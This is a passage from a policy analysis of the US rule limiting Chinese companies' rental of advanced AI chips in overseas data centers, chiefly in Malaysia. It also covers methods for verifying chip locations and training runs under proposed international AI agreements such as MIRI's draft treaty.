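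Hosts with strict data laws or many local users are harder to replace, but mainly for serving their own market. India can require a company to process Indian data in India, but that gives it little influence over a model the company trains in Tennessee. A host such as the UAE, by contrast, wants to attract training for the rest of the world. Its data centers could host a training run that worries the coalition, but its customers have few technical reasons to stay.

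## How restricted buyers rent chips abroad and how the United States now limits it

Training can take place far from a model's users, so a company in Beijing can do it on chips in Malaysia that it never owns or receives. The company leases a block of servers, often for years, from an operator that has the chips. The operator installs the servers, connects them and gives the company's engineers a login. The engineers send their code and training data from China over the internet and start the job. The job then runs for weeks or months, saving copies of the unfinished model in case something fails.

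The finished model is a file that the engineers can download. The Chinese developer Z.AI is working on a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, the file would be 6 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry it to China in about 80 minutes. A company can also leave a copy abroad and serve its customers from rented chips.

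### Why export rules did not cover renting

US rules already required a license to deliver advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, so ByteDance could not avoid this requirement by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance.

Renting chips fell outside the export rules because those rules governed the movement of goods, software and technology. When a Chinese customer rents chips in Malaysia, the chips go there from Taiwan and stay, and the customer receives only the results of their calculations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had taken this view since 2009, reaffirmed it in 2014 and treated software similarly. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its server as long as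 they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

This approach made more sense in 2009, years before anyone trained large AI models on rented chips. It still has one advantage for Washington, because rented chips stay outside China and the operator can cut the customer off, while a chip smuggled to Shenzhen is permanently out of reach. But a customer who is cut off keeps the models it has already trained.

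### What is known about ByteDance and Megaspeed

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers (cited in 황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). ByteDance's best-known project in the region is a 36,000-chip cluster that it and Aolani reportedly planned in Malaysia. It is unclear how much of the cluster Aolani has built.

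ByteDance may also account for much of the revenue of DayOne, the Singapore data center company that ended its contracts with Speedmatrix. DayOne earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer and 84.3 percent from its top two. Reuters presumes that the largest customer is ByteDance, 황 writes. The revenue shares are more certain than the customer's identity, and neither shows how many chips ByteDance uses at DayOne.

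Megaspeed's internal records support the accusation that it rented chips in Johor to Alibaba, but before November 2026 such rentals did not in themselves break US export rules. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips into China, which would have required a license, but they have not said that they can prove it.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China. Huang also faces allegations of ties to Chinese intelligence, which she describes as unproven.

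*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites three people who said Chinese companies expected Washington to tighten its rules and tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad while they could.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The US government gave no estimate of the total when it announced its new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's rental market for the latest American chips. The two best-known projects give a rough idea of the quantities.

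| Project | Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani for ByteDance | 36,000 Blackwell chips at about 2.5 each | 90,000 |
| Megaspeed, low estimate | 114 megawatts leased from YTL and DayOne, at 2,000 per megawatt | 228,000 |
| Megaspeed, high estimate | $12 billion in Nvidia deals, at $28,000 each | 430,000 |

Together the projects would total 320,000 to 520,000 H100-equivalents. If China holds 10 percent of a world total of 44 million, it has roughly 4.4 million at home, and these projects would add 7 to 12 percent to that. This estimate would be too high if the companies never carried out some of the deals or if other customers used part of the capacity. It is probably too low as a measure of everything Chinese companies rent, because it leaves out every other operator.

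Some developers depend on foreign chips much more than that average suggests. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, usually releases a major model every six months. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between models to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If release timing depended only on computing power, a doubling of that gap would imply that Moonshot gets about half of its computing power abroad. This estimate is crude because Moonshot also needs time for research and could give its remaining chips to its most urgent project.

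### The control on chips for rental

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", so it applied at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule controls the chips that make renting possible, rather than simply redefining renting as an export. It does this through an "end-use control" in a new section, § 744.24. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. Officials will review license applications case by case, so approval is possible.

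In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. The new rule also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A server seller in California therefore can't rely on a Malaysian buyer's word if the buyer's website advertises its services in Chinese to AI developers in Hangzhou. But a seller that checks carefully and is deceived may not have the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

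Whether the rule covers a customer depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Apex, the Singapore company in the Megaspeed records, counts as Chinese because Alibaba owns it. A Singapore company with a Chinese founder but no Chinese parent would not automatically count. But the rule also covers "indirect access", so a Chinese company can't avoid it by having such a firm rent the chips on its behalf.

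"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites whose networks let them operate as one by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data. An operator that rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 on the Indonesian island of Batam stays below the limit at each site, but exceeds it if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

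US law normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. The end-use control has no such exemption, so a seller cannot avoid it by building American chips into a foreign server.

The most far-reaching provision covers chips an operator already has. If a data center received its chips lawfully and later begins renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. This fits the older law because a "transfer" can mean a change in how someone uses an item, even if the item stays where it is. The duty applies to whoever has the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. A Malaysian operator could need a US license to sign a new Chinese customer, even if no American takes part in the deal.

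Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty is a loss of future supply and would not shut down the chips they already have.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS considers these less dangerous. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Alibaba, which runs online stores. It also gives customers who want to train language models a reason to describe their work as recommendation, since the same chips can be used for both.

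### How many chips reach the limit

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the calculation uses whichever length gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

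12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The table repeats the calculation for two newer Nvidia chips, using the company's ratings for its standard eight-chip servers. Nvidia runs the same chips slightly faster in its largest systems, so it would take fewer of them to reach the limit.

| Chip | Operations per second, in trillions | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 | About 760 |
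| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | About 222 |

The B300 gets its high rating from 4-bit calculations, which developers use mainly to run finished models. In 8-bit calculations, which are more common in training, it is about as fast as a B200. A Chinese company that rents 222 B300s for training therefore gets about a third less useful computing power than one that rents 333 B200s, although both are at the limit.

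Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low, and it is low for a company whose main business is renting chips to Chinese developers. At a late November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a customer at the threshold would spend only about $14 million a year. The cluster planned for Aolani would be about 120 times the threshold. Garcia Herrero also says the threshold covers almost any AI data center, but it applies to the computing power that Chinese customers receive, not to the size of the data center. A large data center with mostly Japanese customers could therefore still rent 200 B300s to a Chinese company without a license.

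How much the limit restricts an operator depends heavily on whether it has to add its Chinese customers together. Three unrelated companies that each rent 300 H100s would be well below the limit separately but above it combined. The law firm Wiley describes the limit in terms of what one company receives, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and recommends that operators comment on how the agency adds up computing power.

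The limit is far too small for a frontier training run today. The run in the weakest-link example used 50,000 H100-equivalents for three months and would take more than 16 years on 760 H100s. But the limit is enough for useful work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said it trained its V3 model of December 2024 in about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. On 760 H100s, the same training would take about five months. If the computing power needed for a given ability has continued to halve every eight months, a model as good as V3 would now take less than three weeks. A fixed limit will therefore allow more capable models over time.

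### Licenses for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no customer is Chinese. BIS says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS left out Norway and South Africa, although The Information had reported before the rule came out that it would cover them, according to 황.

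The exclusion for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion applies only to the country license, so an American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without one but still needs a separate license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba.

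The table applies both parts of the rule to some invented cases.

| Case | Country license | End-use license |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator buys 1,000 B300s for Japanese customers | Yes | No |
| An American cloud company sends 1,000 B300s to its own site in Malaysia for local customers | No, but the exporter reports it | No |
| The same American company later rents all 1,000 to a Chinese developer | No | Yes, for the change of use |
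| A Norwegian operator buys 1,000 B300s and plans to rent 100 to a Chinese developer | No | No, at 5.4 million TPP |
| The same Norwegian operator plans to rent 500 of them to that developer | No | Yes, at 27 million TPP |
| A Norwegian operator buys 500 B300s to run a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No | No, because of the exemption |

The country license requires sellers to Malaysia to apply even if they know of no Chinese customer. BIS can then ask about customers before the chips leave, instead of having to prove later that the seller knew of a Chinese one. Hosts outside the five countries aren't covered by this requirement, though some already face licenses under older rules. Norway, Japan or the UAE could therefore attract Chinese customers away from Malaysia, although the end-use control would still apply there.

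The control has a larger gap inside the United States. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it apparently does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in an American data center. US authorities can at least inspect such a site and order its operator to stop the rental.

A Chinese company could also get computing power by designing its own AI chip and having it made abroad, or by using a company in another country as the designer. A third part of the rule closes this route. Chip factories and packaging companies already have to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centers, and therefore restricted, unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut this presumption if the designer is in a country subject to the license requirement. Garcia Herrero says that TSMC and Samsung now need a license for chips designed in China or in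 the four Southeast Asian countries.

### The first effects

Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), published on 1 December. Asian data centers began looking for new customers. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said they were "trying to broker it into the US", according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026).

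The average price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. That is a small drop if Chinese companies are the main customers in the region. Most of them may still have been using their chips, since existing services can continue until February. American demand may also be strong enough to absorb much of the capacity they give up.

Operators with large debts and few customers have the most to lose. 황 explains that data center companies in the region often sign a long lease with one big customer and borrow against the expected rent. DayOne raised about $3.67 billion more for its Johor sites in October 2026, a month before the rule. An operator with American technology companies among its tenants could replace lost Chinese business more easily.

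The effect on Chinese AI is harder to isolate because American developers have also become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards, according to The Business Times. The new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also attributes the Chinese companies' difficulties to both the chip restrictions and the safeguards against distillation.

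Z.AI has found a partial substitute for more computing power. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. The forecast of a longer gap for Moonshot assumes that it loses all its foreign computing power, but the rule allows licenses and small rentals. The rule will probably delay the developers that depend most on foreign chips by some months. That would be a substantial gain for a coalition that wants to slow Chinese AI, but it would do little for one that wants to prevent a particular kind of dangerous training run, because the developer could still carry out the run later.

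### Criticism and action in Congress

BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This matters in practice because BIS will have to process licenses and investigate violations under a rule it did not write.

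Lawyers for the industry object most to the treatment of existing data centers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 could point to the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, which treated computing capacity as a service. If BIS now argues that some of those arrangements were unlawful, the operator may have to decide whether applying for a license would mean admitting a violation. Nvidia had opposed wider controls on overseas data centers for some time, according to The Information, as cited by 황.

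Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would close "dangerous export control loopholes".

The House had already passed a bill on the same problem, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology, but it also needed the Senate's approval. Johnson reports that BIS based its own rule on the 2018 act without this amendment. That is probably why the rule regulates the sale and use of chips instead of the cloud service itself.

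Legislation would let BIS control chip rentals directly, perhaps including those inside the United States, without having to treat a new customer as a transfer of chips. A later administration could still issue generous licenses or decline to enforce the law, but it could not repeal the law by itself, as it could a regulation like the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What the seller cannot see

The rule gives the United States a say over how companies use chips in Johor without asking Malaysia, which is strong evidence for the view that chip-supplying states are enough. But its main conditions depend on facts that a seller in California can't easily check. The seller would have to know who ultimately owns the customer, how many chips the customer uses, whether two sites are linked, and whether the job is for a recommendation system or a language model. Some of those facts can change long after the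 sale.

The operator knows more, but it earns the rent, so it has a reason to accept a convenient explanation. The host government can demand the operator's records and send in an inspector. BIS can ask for similar access as a condition of a license, but an operator that never applies for one hasn't agreed to that access.

Sellers can deal with this uncertainty by refusing doubtful customers. Within days, some stopped supplying smaller cloud companies that served any Chinese firms. That is stricter than the rule, which permits small rentals and offers licenses for larger ones. Sellers lose little by being strict while chips are scarce, because other buyers will take the chips. If supply catches up with demand, turning customers away will lose them more sales.

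Washington does not expect sellers and operators to enforce the rule by themselves, so it also wants help from the hosts. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. It can also blacklist the companies involved. These threats give a host a reason to help without making it a member of a coalition.

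Operators with Chinese customers have to choose by 17 February 2027 whether to apply for a license, end the contracts or continue without permission. A company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips has good reason to comply. One that already has all the chips it can afford and gets most of its revenue from a single Chinese customer might earn more by keeping that customer until the chips wear out. The threat of future export restrictions would hardly deter it, and stopping it would probably require action by the host government.

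## Control at the chip factory compared with control at the data center

When suppliers refuse to sell an operator more chips, how much it loses depends on how fast everyone else adds them. The same is true of a state that stays outside a coalition. A short calculation shows what a supplier can achieve by controlling who receives new chips (control at fabrication) and what requires controlling who may run what on chips already installed (control at the point of use).

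### What happens to a holdout that gets no new chips

Suppose a holdout state has a share s of the world's installed stock, which means all the AI chips in place at a given time. If the stock grows g-fold each year, the state gets no new chips and none wear out, then its share after n years is:

s ÷ gⁿ

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth for a more recent year. Capacity was 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, according to Epoch's data page *Largest AI Data Center*, so at either rate it would now be around 40 million. A holdout with 10 percent of that, roughly China's current share, would have about 4 million.

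Those 4 million chips would also become more useful, because training a given model takes fewer calculations each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number falls by two-thirds each year. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The last column of the table applies that estimate to the holdout's chips.

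| Years without new chips | Share if the world's stock triples each year | Share if it grows 2.6-fold | Chips the holdout has | Chips needed today for the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 4 million | 4 million |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4 million | 12 million |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 4 million | 36 million |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4 million | 108 million |

After three years the holdout has almost disappeared from the world rankings, yet it can train models that would require more than twice the world's current stock with today's methods. This assumes that better methods reach the holdout. It would improve more slowly if the leading developers kept theirs secret.

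Chips wear out, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ignores retirements because the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's stock. Ignoring them is less safe for a holdout, whose chips are all getting older. If a fifth of its chips failed every year, the holdout would have about 2 million left after three years, and its share would be 0.2 percent. But those 2 million would still do as much training as 55 million chips today.

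Control at fabrication therefore works well for keeping a rival behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, describes a "performance effect" in which the developers with the most computing power still get the best models from a better training method after it spreads to everyone. A coalition that cares only about who is ahead can concentrate on the largest owners of chips and let the holdout's share shrink.

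Control at fabrication is much worse at limiting the size of training runs. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations involved in training. That is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. One percent of the holdout's chips could reach the limit in about seven hours, and cutting off the supply of new chips would not prevent that.

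Whether a lead is enough depends partly on how well more advanced AI can protect people from less advanced AI. If the leaders' systems could reliably block any attack planned with a holdout's older models, a coalition would have less need for a cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that the leaders' systems could do this, because they think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker. They also expect periods when attackers can use a new capability before defenders have caught up.

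### What inspectors can check at the factory

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists ease of measurement among the reasons to regulate AI through computing power. Computing power is easiest to measure at the factory, where the chips are still in one place.

An inspector at the chip factory would first count the processors leaving the production line and the special memory that goes into each AI chip, then compare those numbers with the finished chips at the packaging plant and the servers at the assembler. A shortfall between two stages would mean some chips had gone missing. Serial numbers would link each chip to the kind of registry and chain of custody that Belfield proposes.

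None of this needs new technology. According to the verification report, an ownership registry is highly feasible within a year, and fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues think most AI chips come from only two or three of TSMC's plants. They say inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The inspectors would need consent from Taiwan and the other chip-supplying states, and from China for Chinese factories, but not from Malaysia or the UAE.

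Today's public information is much less precise than a factory count would be. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports, analysts and the press. Its ranges typically extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. With a range that wide, the true number could be as low as 1.3 million or as high as 3 million.

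Even an exact count of chips would not reveal that a buyer was acting for someone else. Inspectors could have counted every chip that Huawei's shell company obtained from TSMC without noticing anything wrong.

A registry that began today would also miss the chips already installed. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, new chips will make up 67 percent of it after one year, 89 percent after two and 96 percent after three. The remaining 4 percent would still be today's 40 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had worn out. Scher and colleagues reject a plan that covers only new chips, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the total.

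### What inspectors can check at the data center

The registry shows where an installed server should be, but someone has to confirm that it is there and find out what it is doing. The table lists the main methods. The readiness ratings come mostly from the 2024 verification report, but a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on making chips secure enough to monitor remotely.

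| Question | Method | Does it work today? | Does it need the host's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Inspectors count them and check a sample of serial numbers, then leave cameras and seals | Yes | Yes |
| Has a chip moved? | The chip answers timed signals from servers in known places | Partly: it could catch smugglers, but a capable state could fake the answers | Not if the maker builds it in; yes for adding secure hardware later |
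| Who is the customer? | The operator checks identities and keeps records | Yes, if the operator is honest | Not always: the operator's home state may be able to demand the records |
| How much power does the site use? | Satellites look for heat, substations and power lines; officials check grid records | Yes, for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Not for satellites; yes for grid records |
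| Are the chips training a model or serving one? | Inspectors limit the network links or rerun a sample of jobs | Limiting links is nearly ready; secure reruns are not | Yes |
| Are the declarations honest? | Inspectors visit at short notice and interview staff | Yes | Yes |

The location check depends on a secret key inside each chip, which proves that the right chip is answering. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a device in Johor while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but MIRI's researchers did not know how well it would resist a government with the chip in its laboratory. They suggested adding a separate secure processor and a casing that destroys the chip if opened. They expected development to take one or two years, and manufacturing and installation another year. Technicians would have to reach every chip.

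Power use reveals only the larger sites. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. In 2023, around 500 data centers had more than 10 megawatts, and most of them contained no AI chips. Chips' computing power per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in three years a site with the same computing power would need only 1.5 megawatts.

A coalition that wants to allow some uses of AI also has to distinguish training a model from serving it (running the finished model for users). The most practical method relies on chips exchanging much more data during training than during serving. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the constant updates that a large training run needs. *Mechanisms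 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code. Someone would still have to enter the building, change the cables and make sure that nobody changed them back. The method would also work less well if developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

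Alternatively, the operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the results. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. This becomes harder as sites get larger. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 280,000 hours of H100 time, while 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for 96 percent of those hours. With 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for 99.6 percent. Inspectors would also need a data center that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which could take years to build.

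Even a perfect test for training would leave some risks uncovered. Ansari points out that developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴, so a model trained at the treaty's limit could match one trained well above it. If a dangerous model already exists, a coalition has to watch every data center that could run it, and many more sites can run a model than can train one.

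### Tracking chips instead of looking for data centers

MIRI's verification report recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centers when governments distrust each other, mainly because a government could hide the data centers. Developers can already spread one training run over several sites, and MIRI expects them to get better at it. To evade a limit on 100,000-chip clusters, a state could use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and each site would look like an ordinary data center from outside. The state might accept a 30 percent higher cost for secrecy.

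Most inspections of data centers would also find no AI chips, because AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power that data centers used when MIRI wrote the report. Chips are closer to what the agreement regulates, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. MIRI still recommends monitoring both, and thinks monitoring data centers alone may be enough for a government that only regulates companies at home.

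The chip-supplying states can't handle control alone, because chips also have to be tracked after they leave the factory. Until chips have a secure way to report their own location, inspectors have to count them in the data center, which requires the host's permission. Inspectors can use the factory's records to learn how many chips to expect in Johor, but not to confirm that the chips are still there.

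*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests using export controls on AI chips to reduce the number of host countries, so that an agreement would need fewer governments. It raises the option of the United States refusing chips by default to any country that is not a close ally, but warns that this could speed up China's chip production and reduce US influence. The plan conflicts with the proposal by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that more democracies should host data centers. It would also be harder to carry out now than in 2024 because Malaysia and the Gulf states have bought many more chips since then.

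### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty of November 2025 is much more ambitious. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve each run in that range in writing.

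Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility declared by the host and continuously monitored by inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on a cluster below the threshold would be possible but impractical. The US limit on computing power for Chinese companies, 12 million TPP, is about 47 times as high as this threshold.

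Each member would have 120 days to find its clusters, move the smaller ones into monitored facilities and give the treaty's technical body a list of every chip. The member would then update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

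Scher and colleagues expect foreign intelligence agencies to know already where the largest sites are, but they expect finding sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents to depend increasingly on the host's own authorities. A Malaysian official could require companies to report their chips, check distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, or pose as a buyer to expose a smuggler. A foreign agency could do some of this from abroad, but an undercover operation in Malaysia would violate its sovereignty.

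The draft gives those authorities no say over the rules. An executive council makes the main decisions, and its first members are the United States and China. Both must agree on every new decision, and either can veto proposals from the technical body. The council may later admit other states, including those with "specific leverage over AI development", which a large host might claim to have. Most hosts would remain ordinary members, who could join some of the council's discussions if invited but would have no vote.

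In return, a host could keep and buy AI chips. Members would by default refuse to sell chips to states outside the treaty, although companies from those states could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If a state persisted in dangerous AI development, members could impose sanctions and eventually take direct action to disrupt it. Taiwan, the most important chip-supplying state, might not sign the treaty because of its disputed status. The draft suggests that it could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

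Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty today, and the United States and China lead separate coalitions. The draft also relies on local officials to find clusters that their own government may want to hide. Members could request an inspection at short notice or encourage whistleblowers, but foreign inspectors would first need to suspect a particular building. An honest host is therefore much more useful to this treaty than a reluctant one. The draft offers hosts chips and safety as reasons to be honest, but it doesn't give them a share in the decisions.

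### How the threshold changes the number of hosts

The number of host states a coalition needs depends largely on the size of the smallest cluster it wants to monitor. The table combines the draft treaty's figures with a price of $28,000 per H100-equivalent, taken from the Aolani project in Malaysia.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Approximate cost | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft's target for registering it | Most useful methods for foreign agencies |
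|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2.8 billion | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | $280 million | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | $28 million | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 100 | $2.8 million | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | $450,000 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

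If the threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents, a coalition has to cover fairly few sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the world total was then about 30 million H100-equivalents, those sites averaged about 150,000 each. Most very large sites are in the United States, so the coalition would probably need no more than about ten other host states. Aolani's planned cluster, at about 90,000 H100-equivalents, would fall just below the threshold.

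A threshold of 10,000 chips would include Aolani's cluster and the one that ByteDance has reportedly considered in Indonesia. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 17 countries, including the United States and China, where customers could rent chips suited to training in 2023. Adding Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE gives about 20 hosts. This is a rough estimate, since some of the 2023 sites probably had fewer than 10,000 chips and other countries have since built larger ones.

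At a threshold of 1,000 chips, a national research center or a large bank could afford a cluster, and the number of host states probably rises to several dozen. At 16 chips, almost every country matters, because three standard eight-chip servers in the same building exceed the threshold, and a university could own them without its government knowing. Satellites can't find a cluster that small, so the coalition would need officials in each country to look for it.

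A high threshold is easier to enforce but leaves many chips unmonitored. If only 5 percent of the world's current stock were in clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents, that would still be 2 million, enough for 400 clusters of 5,000. A developer would need 20 of those clusters, possibly in several countries, for a distributed run equal to a 100,000-chip site.

The threshold also has to fall over time to have the same effect. If training needs a third as many calculations each year, then three years from now 370 chips will be able to do what takes 10,000 today. A coalition that began with 20 hosts would then need dozens. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better training methods. They think a ban is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a host's police would also have to enforce this ban, which would be harder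 than policing data centers because researchers are easier to hide.

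## Malaysia and its neighbors as hosts

A coalition that wants to monitor smaller clusters has to rely on local officials, who may have to enforce rules their government did not write. Malaysia has been in that position since 2025. The United States wants it to enforce US rules meant to keep American chips from reaching China, but many of Malaysia's data centers depend on Chinese customers. Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand face similar American demands and have different ties to the two AI coalitions.

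### Johor's boom and its limits

Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, which paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity and land. Many builders went to Johor instead. Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. A lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, said that YTL had announced projects with both Nvidia and the Chinese data center company GDS, across the street from each other. The international arm of GDS has since become DayOne, the landlord that is now cutting off Speedmatrix.

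Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government has approved 117 projects, and Tan reports that 55 of them were operating in November 2026. Data center and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) made up 35 percent of all the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

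Electricity will probably limit this growth. The 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than Peninsular Malaysia's 2024 peak of about 20,000 megawatts. At 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, AI data centers on that scale would hold 47 million of them, more than the world has today. So companies will either leave much of this capacity unbuilt or use it for ordinary cloud services. Water is also a constraint because many data centers use it for cooling, and Johor has a committee that vets new projects partly for that reason.

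A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved more electricity than they needed to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients. The manager thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new US rules. That estimate is one anonymous person's guess, but the electricity figures also suggest the plans were inflated.

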